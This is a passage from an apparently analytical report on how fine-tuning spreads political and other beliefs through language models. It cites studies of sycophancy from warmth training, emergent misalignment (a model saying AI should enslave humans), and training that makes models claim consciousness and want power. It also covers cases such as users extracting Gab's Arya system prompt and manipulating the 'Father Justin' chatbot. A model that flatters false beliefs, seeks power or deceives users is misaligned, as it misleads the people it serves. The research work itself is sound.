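A group can also get an agreeable model without writing down a doctrine, by training on whatever its audience likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose one.

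The simplest training method fine-tuned the model, using the supervised loss, on the message that most of the audience preferred, so the audience rather than the builder chose the training examples. A second version, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The prompts told the models to stay truthful throughout, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims.

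El and Zou's headline figures for sales and elections pair gains from one training run with harms from another. The table reports gains and harms from the same run, using the text feedback version.

| Market | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
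| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of messages for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One candidate's statement went from vaguely defending the Constitution to opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. In one social media post, a reported death toll of at least 78 became 80.

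The best-known figure from this work, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, means about three more false posts per hundred. Llama's posts became more popular and less false, so pleasing an audience does not always require falsehood. The gains in approval seem to carry over to people, at least in sales, where human readers preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

A group risks training a model without anyone choosing what it learns. If the group trained a chatbot on the answers its members rated highest, the chatbot would pick up whatever members enjoyed hearing, including claims the group had never taught. Its answers would then reflect the members' tastes, even if members took them for the group's doctrine.

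### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the evidence that a model has adopted a political doctrine comes from questionnaires written for people. Many offer four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and no way to decline. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Röttger and others, which found that models forced into this format gave substantively different answers from those they gave in their own words. Adding a "maybe" does not solve the problem, because that answer could mean indifference, uncertainty or a refusal to answer.

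Refusals matter because developers train many chatbots to stay out of politics. Wachter and colleagues let models answer 105 prompts freely, had another model sort the answers by degree of agreement, and gave refusals their own category. They then estimated the chance of a refusal separately from the political direction of the answers. In standard form, the refusal model is

P(refusal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

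where θ is the chatbot's position on the scale, β is the point on the scale at which a given question produces refusals half the time, and α is how sharply that question separates one chatbot from another. They concluded that unmodified models often avoid political questions rather than take a side. Fine-tuning on partisan answers may therefore change a model's willingness to answer as well as its views, and a forced choice cannot separate the two.

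A single score can hide other differences too. On Chen and colleagues' scale, a model that always gives neutral answers scores zero, and so does one that is strongly left-wing on half the questions and equally right-wing on the other half. Agiza and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to five prompts, but their list repeats one, so the grades rest on four questions. Three of these are about the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, subjects that come up often in posts from Truth Social and political Reddit forums.

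The wording of the instructions can also push a model towards a partisan answer. Chen and colleagues' template for generating responses calls for one "that reflects a distinct political ideology". Paschalides and colleagues trained their models under a system message describing "an entity with a strong and unwavering political ideology". A user who asks a plain question without such instructions may get a milder reply. There is little direct evidence on how much small changes in wording affect doctrine models. A simple check is to put the same proposition both ways, since a model that agrees both that taxes should rise and that they should not is agreeing with whatever it is given.

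Open questions can reveal what a questionnaire misses. When Slocum and colleagues asked fine-tuned models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. Some models also mentioned it unprompted, although mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made this less common. The question probably worked because the synthetic training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. It might work less well on a chatbot trained on a group's own sermons, which present the doctrine as obvious.

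## How training on one subject changes a model's views on others

Slocum and colleagues knew which surprising beliefs to look for in their models because they had planted them. A builder's model may also pick up opinions that nobody wrote into the training data. Chen and colleagues had already shown that training a model on openly partisan answers about one subject shifts its answers on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, published in July 2026, Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat got the same result by training on dry economics answers and even on remarks about music. They use the term "ideological generalisation" for a shift in a model's views on many subjects after training on a narrow stance about one.

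### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues started with 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. They had Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. In the right-leaning answer to the tax question, Claude recommended narrow taxes at low rates and warned that taxing capital discourages investment. In the left-leaning answer, it recommended taxing capital gains and inherited wealth and spending more on enforcement. Both answers read like a textbook. The researchers had told Claude to avoid political parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moral language about fairness or freedom, and the finished data passed OpenAI's moderation check.

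They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on each set of answers. A run took about 183,000 tokens of training, which would cost eight cents at the price given earlier for Qwen3-8B. They built other datasets in the same way:

- 100 short answers about musical taste, with a right-coded version that prefers country and a left-coded one that prefers pop, indie and hip-hop
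- 100 answers about food safety
- 62 answers to business and finance questions
- 50 answers to workplace questions, in the voice of a human-resources (HR) consultant

To see what else had changed, they asked each model about ten subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, health, education and history before 1900. GPT-4.1 acted as the LLM judge and scored every answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on a question is

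Δ = mean score after training − mean score before training

where each mean covers several answers to the same question. They then averaged Δ over all the questions on a subject. If a model's answers about the environment scored 0.63 before training and 0.38 after, Δ is −0.25, a move to the right. The judge's instructions count implicit signals as well as stated positions. For example, blaming a problem on institutions scores as left-leaning and stressing individual responsibility scores as right-leaning.

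### How far the views spread

Training on right-leaning economics shifted the model's views on other subjects by an average of −0.186, and training on left-leaning economics shifted them by +0.168. In a separate set of results, which averages five answers per question, both shifts were about 0.20 in size. In those results, the right-leaning version moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Even its answers about shopping and working life moved by nearly 0.2, though its answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles hardly changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so someone who tested only general ability would not have noticed the change in views.

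The finance answers, on questions such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, produced about three-quarters of the economics shift in each direction. The HR answers produced a shift of +0.152, about 90% of the shift from left-leaning economics, with a quarter as many examples. The HR result is easier to explain than the finance result because the HR answers already take sides on social questions. For example, they tell managers that using the wrong pronouns causes real harm and that women's higher rate of leaving is a systemic problem.

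Along with the mean shifts, the table shows scores on the economic axis of the Political Compass, where negative scores are left-leaning. It also shows scores for answers to two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing or left-wing views, on a scale from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Mean shift (Δ) | Political Compass | Extreme right-wing prompts | Extreme left-wing prompts |
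|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | −8.4 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | −4.0 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | −3.5 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | −10.0 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded music | −0.22 | +3.4 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded music | +0.15 | −9.6 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Training on right-coded music had the most dramatic effect, although the 100 training answers never mention a party or a policy. GPT-4.1 originally agreed most with the Greens on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters to parties. After the music training, it agreed most with the AfD, the furthest-right party in the Bundestag. When someone asked only what it thought about Jewish people, it gave a wildly false figure for their share of Congress. Some of the music answers do express more than taste, however, such as one that recommends "Real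 songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy" for children.

Graham and colleagues intended the balanced economics version to have no slant, yet it scored as high as the right-leaning version on the extreme right-wing prompts and slightly further right on the Political Compass. When they reran the right-wing prompts with more answers, the balanced version showed a little over half of the right-leaning version's increase. Some of the change must therefore come from something the datasets share, perhaps the academic voice or a habit of answering directly where GPT-4.1 would have refused or hedged. Some prompts also ask for extreme answers, so a model that makes the best case for violent revolution when told to do so is partly just following instructions.

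The right-leaning economics version also started far to the left. It moved more than four points on the Political Compass but stayed on the left, and it still agreed most with the Greens on the German quiz. A conservative who trained it would have a model that was less left-wing but not conservative.

All these training answers came from Claude, so Graham and colleagues also tested human-written question-and-answer pages from think tanks. Training on right-leaning pages, from organisations such as the Heritage Foundation, shifted the model by −0.07, and training on left-leaning pages shifted it by +0.11. The share of highly extreme answers to the extreme-views prompts rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning pages and to 5.1% after training on the left-leaning ones. These results show that the effect does not depend on synthetic data, but they provide little evidence of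 how far a single narrow stance spreads, because the pages are openly political and cover several subjects.

### The same examples in a prompt

If a model merely followed the pattern of its examples, showing it a few should work as well as training on them. Graham and colleagues tested this by putting five of the training pairs in a system prompt, with an instruction to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic. For the right-leaning answers, the shift on economics itself was −0.21 with this few-shot prompting and −0.26 with training. For the left-leaning answers, it was +0.17 with prompting and +0.24 with training.

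On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model by +0.15 on average, compared with about +0.20 for training, and on three of the ten subjects there was no clear difference between the two methods. But right-leaning examples in the prompt moved it by only −0.01, compared with −0.20 for training. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the model left by 0.11, while training moved it right by 0.31.

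Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a quick preview of the direction in which training will push a model. That seems sound for the left-leaning data, but a builder who relied on it for the right-leaning data would have expected almost no change outside economics. The researchers also checked the method on published data that trains GPT-4.1 to claim it is conscious. Averaged over 20 attitudes, prompting and training gave similar rates (27% and 32%), but the rates for single attitudes could differ widely. For example, the prompted model expressed a wish for more power 87% of the time, and the trained model did so 51% of the time.

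The prompted model also saw five examples, while the trained one saw 200, so some of the gap may come from the number of examples rather than from training itself. GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, and five conservative answers may be too few to overcome that.

### Smaller effects under other tests

The effect was smaller in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. Training on right-leaning economics moved the model by −0.04, and training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09. Balanced economics moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did, so this measure shows no sign that the conservative answers made Gemma more conservative. The result was clearer in a test where the model chose between two prewritten replies. Gemma chose the left-coded reply 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced economics and 21% after right-leaning economics.

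OpinionsQA, a benchmark built from 1,506 questions in Pew surveys, compares a model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans, so it needs no judge. GPT-4.1's similarity to Democrats exceeded its similarity to Republicans by 0.047, on a scale where a perfect match with either party is 1. Training on right-leaning economics cut this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072. These changes are very small, partly because the average includes many subjects, such as automation, on which the two versions gave nearly the same answers. On gun policy in 2020, the gap was −0.03 for the right-leaning version and +0.21 for the left-leaning one.

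Mixing ordinary data into the training set reduces these shifts. Graham and colleagues retrained the models with 200 everyday questions about coding and household tasks alongside the 200 on economics. The left-leaning shift halved to +0.10 but remained measurable on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift almost vanished, shrinking to −0.02, and was measurable only on the environment and on science and technology. They suggest that dilution weakens the effect of the right-leaning data more because that data works against GPT-4.1's existing lean.

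The main results still depend on LLM judges. Three other models rescored the answers, and their scores almost always matched GPT-4.1's on the direction of the shifts but differed on their size. GPT-4o scored the right- and left-leaning shifts at −0.14 and +0.24, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored them at −0.21 and +0.15, so these figures don't establish that one side's views spread more than the other's. No people rated the answers, and language models may share a stereotype of what a conservative sounds like.

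The forced-choice test is the best evidence that the judges are measuring something real. GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded reply in 70% of cases before training, 42% after training on right-leaning economics and 86% after training on left-leaning economics. These figures average both orders of the replies, because the models tended to favour whichever came first. An earlier version of the test always listed the right-coded reply first, which exaggerated the rightward shifts.

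### When only the tone changes

The food-safety data came in three versions: scientifically accurate answers, pseudoscience, and a version meant to keep the accurate content but in the voice of a wellness magazine. Graham and colleagues then gave each model 40 messages from users describing dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping insulin in the belief that blocked chakras cause diabetes. A judge scored how firmly the model's replies challenged the delusion or plan, on a scale from 0 to 1.

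GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 before training. Training on the wellness voice lowered the score to 0.58, and training on the pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, but the wellness version replied that wanting to take "decisive action" was completely understandable.

The drop to 0.58 is weaker evidence about tone than it appears, partly because the rewritten answers differ slightly in content. In one published example, the scientific answer mentions that Listeria can grow in a refrigerator and the wellness answer leaves this out. The right-leaning finance version also fell even lower, to 0.51, after training unrelated to health or wellness. The fall to 0.10 is too large to doubt, but that model also lost 16 percentage points on school mathematics, so general damage may have contributed.

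A larger experiment gives better evidence that tone matters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, and told it to preserve the meaning and the facts. They trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

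The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 12.1 points when the user also made an emotional remark. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

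Their controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these versions did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, so the training had not simply removed their safeguards. Warm replies tended to be shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also led to more errors, though less consistently.

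None of the training replies was meant to teach a false belief, but the models became more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to accept whatever false belief the user brought. A group that trains a chatbot on its teachings, rewritten in a comforting pastoral voice, may therefore find that it also agrees with members' private mistakes, including ones the group would want corrected.

### Why one opinion brings others with it

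The leading explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict people's writing and so learns which opinions tend to go together. For example, someone who writes that taxes on capital destroy investment is more likely than average to favour long prison sentences. Training on 200 such answers can reduce the loss by changing only how the model handles economics, or by making it write more like the kind of person who gives those answers, including when the subject is prisons. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training reaches the broader change more easily.

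Their results fit this explanation fairly well. When they rewrote the economics answers in a standard chatbot voice but kept the same arguments, the shifts shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 and from +0.20 to +0.16, as expected if a less distinctive speaker brings fewer opinions. The extreme answers also matched the voices. The right-leaning economics version agreed with racial pseudoscience presented in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories, while the food pseudoscience version accepted almost any challenge to mainstream opinion, left or right.

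The strongest support comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to eight unrelated open-ended questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before training. For example, it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1.

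One of their controls used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. That training did not produce similar harmful behaviour. Since the code was identical, the difference must lie in whether the exchange implies that the assistant is malicious, as it does when the assistant slips flaws into a program without telling the user. Other researchers have since found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, a pattern of internal activity that training on hidden flaws like these strengthens and that then appears on questions unrelated to code.

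In another of their datasets, the assistant only continued sequences of numbers. The continuations came from a model instructed to be evil and often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Training on these also led to harmful answers, but mostly when the test questions copied the format of the training data. A persona learned this way apparently appears only in some contexts, so a few casual questions may fail to reveal it.

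*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes a harmless case from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), another paper by Betley and others. Training a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names made it behave in general as if it belonged to the nineteenth century. The names indicated a historical period and nothing malicious, which suggests that the effect extends well beyond good and bad intentions.

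Terry's own experiment went against the explanation. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 answers each to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy's training answers named teams from the American South, and the other's named teams from coastal states. If training makes a model adopt the kind of speaker who would give those answers, the Southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, their political answers changed in much the same way, and both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. When asked to justify their most unusual ratings, they often contradicted themselves or produced nonsense, and one wrote that its 1 out of 9 for gay marriage should have been a 9.

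A team name alone reveals little about a person, which may be why training on team names did not produce consistent politics. Repeating one question 100 times may also have damaged the models. The right-coded music answers did produce consistent politics, perhaps because they gave reasons and hinted at values. The team-name failure doesn't refute the explanation, but it probably limits it to training data that reveals enough about the speaker.

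Graham and colleagues also asked their economics models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose options like right, clockwise and starboard about 54% of the time, compared with 47% before training and about 41% after training on left-leaning economics. Conservative economists don't favor these directions in real life, so some of the spread from one subject to another seems to come from associations between words rather than from the model imitating a kind of speaker.

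In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this generalization inside four small models. They trained left- and right-leaning versions on each of six political subjects and recorded how strongly each neuron, or processing node, responded in the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed on all six subjects. Copying those neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every subject, while copying the activity of neurons specific to one subject mainly affected answers on that subject.

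These shared neurons could be where a model stores something like a political identity, so the finding is compatible with the idea that the model infers a speaker. But when Zhang and colleagues froze these neurons during training, the spread to other subjects fell by only 20% on average. Most of the spread must happen some other way, or through neurons that their method missed.

The original model also affects what spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm from narrow training varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before training partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly. Both Betley and colleagues and Graham and colleagues treat the cause as unsettled. The inferred speaker is the best single explanation for these results, but it is probably incomplete.

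### Wanting one belief and getting several

Suppose a Catholic charity opposes abortion and supports generous welfare and open immigration, and it trains a chatbot only on its writings about abortion. If the inferred-speaker account is right, the chatbot's views on welfare and immigration will drift away from the charity's and towards those of the typical American opponent of abortion, because such people wrote most of the similar text on the web. The problem should be worst for groups with this kind of mix of views, though nobody has tested this directly. A group whose views follow the usual left–right pattern might never notice the drift, or might welcome it.

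The charity's simplest remedy is to include its teaching on welfare and immigration in the training data, so that the examples give a more accurate picture of the speaker. It could also write answers in an ordinary chatbot voice and mix in everyday questions. Both reduced the spread in GPT-4.1, but neither is a complete fix. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code, whereas left-leaning economics kept half its effect when it made up 50% of the data.

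Before releasing the chatbot, the charity should test it on subjects the training data leaves out and ask the original model the same questions. It would also help to train a second copy on neutral answers in the same style for comparison, since balanced economics answers alone moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The extra copy costs almost nothing at these prices, but choosing the questions takes thought because a test can only find drift on the subjects it covers.

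An owner who skips these checks can easily misread the result. A man who trains a model only on his economic views, then finds that it also expresses his views on crime, may think it reached them through independent reasoning. The experiments suggest instead that training on one opinion made the other more likely because the two often appear together in the text the model learned from.

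## Documented models built to endorse a doctrine

Most publicly known chatbots that speak for a doctrine rely on a prompt or a searchable library, and there is no good evidence that their builders changed the underlying model's weights. The clearest exception is Mike Adams's series of models, which began with Neo-LLM and continued with Enoch.

### Neo-LLM and Enoch

Adams announced the project in December 2023. The surgeon David Gorski quotes the announcement in *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023). Adams promised a free chatbot about natural medicine by the end of March 2024, based on open-source models and millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. People would run it on their own computers, out of reach of what he called censorship by technology and drug companies.

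Adams had tried something similar around 2007, with software that analysed the text of 1,000 scanned books and statistically linked nutrients to diseases. The resulting website attracted little interest. He blamed its format, because visitors had to click through lists when they wanted to ask a question.

Gorski thought the real purpose was to sell supplements, and he wondered whether Adams would simply relabel his old search software as AI. Adams's nonprofit has instead published a model on Hugging Face. Its description page, Consumer Wellness Center's *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m*, lists the base as Mistral Nemo, an open-weight model with 12 billion weights from the French company Mistral. The stated method is supervised fine-tuning "to overcome the pro-pharma bias found in nearly all base models". Unlike with most doctrine chatbots, anyone can download this model and the original and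 compare their answers.

The page doesn't mention Neo-LLM or Enoch. But Enoch also has 12 billion weights, and Adams led the work on both, so the published model is probably Enoch or a closely related model. Mistral released Nemo in July 2024, so this version can't be the one Adams promised for March. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, dates the release of Neo-LLM itself to 2024.

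Accounts of the training data differ widely. Crikey reported, and Tangermann repeated, that Neo-LLM was trained on just over 100,000 Natural News articles. According to the Hugging Face page, it was trained on more than 100 million pages of science papers, books, transcripts and articles. By November 2025 Brighteon was claiming more than 10,000 books and "hundreds of millions of pages". These figures may describe different versions, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked any of them.

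Adams could have afforded to train on either amount of text. At the current price for an 8-billion-weight model, one training pass over 100,000 articles averaging 1,000 tokens would cost about $44, and one over a hundred million 500-token pages would cost about $22,000. Adams would have paid more in 2024, and a 12-billion-weight model costs more to train, but even $22,000 is a small part of the $2 million he says he spent. Most of the money probably went on equipment, staff, failed attempts, and collecting and preparing the text.

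At the larger scale, however, nobody can have read most of the training data. One person spending a minute on each of 100 million pages would need 190 years without a break. The Hugging Face page states that a program selected the content, so the model's doctrine depends partly on what that program included.

Adams also overstates how much the model can store. He describes it as the "compressed knowledge" of everything it was trained on, but at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 6 GB, while 100 million pages of plain text would take up roughly 200 GB. A model that small can learn a way of writing and the most frequent claims, but it can't store the details of most of the pages and will tend to make up plausible ones instead.

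One of the answers Adams posted at the launch in July 2025 contains such inventions. He had asked Enoch how the "deep state" tried to destroy Roger Stone, a long-time adviser to Donald Trump whom a jury convicted in 2019 of lying to Congress and tampering with a witness. Adams introduced the answer as evidence that Enoch "even knows about the war on Roger Stone". According to the answer, Stone had cooperated with prosecutors, and the judge later cut his 40-month sentence to 40 days at home. In fact, Stone did not cooperate, and Trump spared him prison by commuting the sentence, which an admirer of Trump would presumably have wanted the answer to mention.

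Adams also describes more ordinary uses. He posted Enoch's instructions for a rosemary tincture, which read like those in any herbal handbook, and he recommends the model for translating, editing and writing headlines. He says it will let alternative journalists research vaccines, the September 11 attacks and the "stolen 2020 election" almost instantly. If Natural News writers use it this way, and Adams trains later versions on their articles, the model will be learning from its own output, which would give him more articles supporting each claim without adding any evidence for it.

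In October 2025 Adams released Enoch 2.0, which added a "wellness coach" and a financial coach. He said the wellness coach knew far more about health than any human doctor. By November a company called Above Phone was selling phones and laptops with the model installed. It runs offline at five or six tokens a second, so a 200-token answer takes a little over half a minute. While a device stays offline, nobody can correct or withdraw the model remotely. Adams presents this as protection against censorship, but it would also stop him from fixing a dangerous medical answer. He promised another model for early 2026, trained on millions more science papers.

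Evidence of how many people use these models is incomplete. A copy of the Hugging Face page from April 2026 showed 734 downloads in one month. That figure excludes downloads from Adams's own site, people who use the chatbot online and phones sold with it installed, and it may count the same person more than once. Tangermann reports that promotional videos for Neo-LLM had tens of thousands of views but that the number of downloads was unclear. Adams's potential audience is much larger. Kremidas-Courtney cites studies that placed Natural News among the five most-shared sources of disinformation on Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic.

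It is even less certain how ordinary users treat the answers. VICE's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories*, another summary of Crikey's reporting, also mentions users who post transcripts as "proof". Kremidas-Courtney adds that Neo-LLM helps users write anti-vaccine petitions. Neither source gives numbers or shows a transcript, and Tangermann's version of the same reporting covers general chatbots as well as custom ones. Adams's posts are still the best evidence of anyone using such a model to validate their own beliefs.

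Kremidas-Courtney's article requires some caution. He credits Adams's supporters with training Neo-LLM, while Adams describes the work as his own. He also writes that content from InfoWars, Alex Jones's conspiracy site, is "now feeding into" customised chatbots, but he names no chatbot and gives no source.

Adams's followers don't accept every claim he makes about AI. In November 2025 he argued in a podcast that open-source AI should replace every member of Congress. The most common reaction to his post about it was a thumbs-down (48, compared with 26 thumbs-up).

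### Models trained on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, made GPT-4chan in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights. According to a petition quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he trained it on more than three million threads from the anonymous forum 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, which is known for racist and antisemitic posts. The model learned to write like the board's users.

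Kilcher then had bots running the model post on the board, where they left about 15,000 replies in one day, more than a tenth of everything posted there. The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale* describes a second day with an improved version, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Users had noticed a prolific poster whose messages carried the flag of the Seychelles, and they argued about who or what it was. Kilcher later said that "Seychelles" had become slang on the board.

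He also released the trained model, the code to run it and a website where anyone could talk to it. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that he emphasised GPT-4chan's result on TruthfulQA, a benchmark in which a model picks the most truthful of several answers. GPT-4chan had slightly outperformed other language models. The questions target common misconceptions, so a model trained on people who scorn popular opinion may reject the tempting wrong answer more often without knowing more about the world. The score doesn't measure whether the board's claims are true, but a less scrupulous builder could easily use such a score to advertise a doctrine model.

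The researchers called the deployment irresponsible in their petition. Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, also opposed unrestricted deployment but thought that a public letter condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Hugging Face's chief executive called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" in a comment on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. Hugging Face at first kept the model available because it considered it useful for research, but with warnings and without the tool for trying it in a browser. It later blocked downloads, but people had already made copies.

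GPT-4chan is the best-documented case of a model trained on an extremist community's writing, but it is only partly an example of a model built to endorse a doctrine. Kilcher built it as an experiment and a provocation, not to promote the board's views, and he didn't cite its output as evidence for them. The board's users also constantly disagree with each other, so a model trained on their posts reproduces their prejudices more reliably than any shared doctrine.

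People more sympathetic to the board's politics soon had better tools. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a Meta model meant for approved researchers, on 4chan. Later that year the extremism researcher Daniel Siegel described /pol/ users who were customising language models to produce antisemitic and racist answers. This is closer to a community building a model of its own beliefs, but "customising" can mean anything from fine-tuning to pasting a paragraph into a prompt. Because the builders were anonymous, it is hard to know which they did or how many people used the results.

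### Arya and GatGPT

Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, launched its own chatbots in January 2024. Its founder, Andrew Torba, had argued a year earlier that Christians needed to build their own AI because large companies were training theirs on a hostile worldview. The default chatbot is called Arya, and others imitated historical figures, including Hitler.

Users soon got Arya to print its system prompt, which instructed it to be unbiased and also to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Arya's instructions by then described it as a right-wing nationalist Christian model.

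The leaked prompt is strong evidence that Gab instructed Arya to hold these views, but it doesn't show whether Gab also fine-tuned the model. The length of the list suggests that Arya's views came largely from the prompt, since a model thoroughly trained on these beliefs wouldn't need to be given them again at the start of every conversation. However, builders can combine prompting and fine-tuning, as Paschalides and colleagues did when they trained their models under a partisan system message. Outsiders can't tell without the weights, so Arya belongs with the prompted chatbots until better evidence appears.

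Even less is known about GatGPT, a chatbot about guns from Defense Distributed, the Texas company that became famous in 2013 for publishing the design of a 3D-printed pistol. The company campaigns for unrestricted access to guns, so a chatbot that shares its position would not be surprising, but GatGPT may be only a specialist reference tool. There is no good public evidence of how it was made, how it answers contested questions or how many people use it.

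### China's Xi Jinping Thought chatbot

In May 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had built a chatbot on "Xi Jinping Thought", the official political philosophy of China's leader. The chatbot draws on seven databases, one on Xi's doctrine and most of the others on internet policy and technology. It can answer questions, write reports, summarise documents and translate between Chinese and English. When the chatbot was announced, the institute was using it but had not opened it to the public.

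The reports call it a model "trained" on Xi's philosophy, but a set of separate databases sounds more like retrieval. It may use both. The institute said it limited the sources because an authoritative collection would make the answers authoritative too. An official could reasonably rely on such a system to learn the Party's position. But the system's agreement with that position would be no evidence that it is correct, since the regulator chose every document to produce that agreement.

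Users have less power in this case than in Adams's. Enoch's users choose it over many competitors, whereas an employee of the institute might have to use the official chatbot and might find it risky to disagree with it. Foreign coverage relied largely on the regulator's announcement, so there is little independent evidence of how the system behaves or whether anyone finds it useful.

### Religious chatbots

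Magisterium AI is an assistant that answers questions about Catholic teaching. Longbeard, a company led by Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in 2023. It searches a library of church documents, which has grown to tens of thousands of texts, and cites them in its answers. Longbeard reasons that general chatbots learn about Catholicism from everyone who writes about it, including people who misunderstand it, while Catholic users often want to know what the Church itself teaches.

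Magisterium AI's main safeguard is its references, because a reader who doubts an answer can open the encyclical or council document it cites. It is therefore close to the church chatbot imagined at the start of the report, and nothing about its design encourages users to treat its answers as independent confirmation of Catholic doctrine.

Magisterium AI relies on retrieval, but Longbeard has also been developing Ephrem, a Catholic language model small enough to run on a personal device. If the company trains Church teaching into Ephrem's weights, it will face the problems that Slocum et al. and Graham et al. found, such as commitments that vary in strength and opinions that spread to other subjects. Without a library for the model to retrieve from, users would also lose the easiest way to check its answers.

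Gloo, a faith technology company, adjusts spiritual answers to each user's beliefs. It serves churches of many denominations, so training one creed into its product would offend some customers. Pat Gelsinger, a former Intel chief executive who leads Gloo's technology work, told TechCrunch in January 2025 that the company would rebuild its chatbot, Kallm, on the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek R1 instead of using OpenAI's models. Gloo describes its goal as a "Christian-aligned" language model, which may or may not involve fine-tuning.

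Gelsinger told *The Guardian* in 2025 that his life's mission was to build technology that would improve everyone's life and hasten Christ's return. Gloo has published a benchmark that scores AI models on how well they support human flourishing, with faith as one of its seven parts. The benchmark lets others see and dispute Gloo's standards, but it isn't an independent test of Gloo's products, because the company decided what counts as a good answer.

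Safeguards in religious chatbots have failed in public. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a California organisation that defends Catholic teaching, released "Father Justin", an animated priest who answered questions about the faith. Although the character drew on a library of Catholic material, users got it to insist that it was a real priest, hear a confession and approve of baptising a baby in Gatorade, a sports drink. The Church allows only priests to hear confessions and accepts only baptism in water. Within days Catholic Answers removed the character's clerical collar and title.

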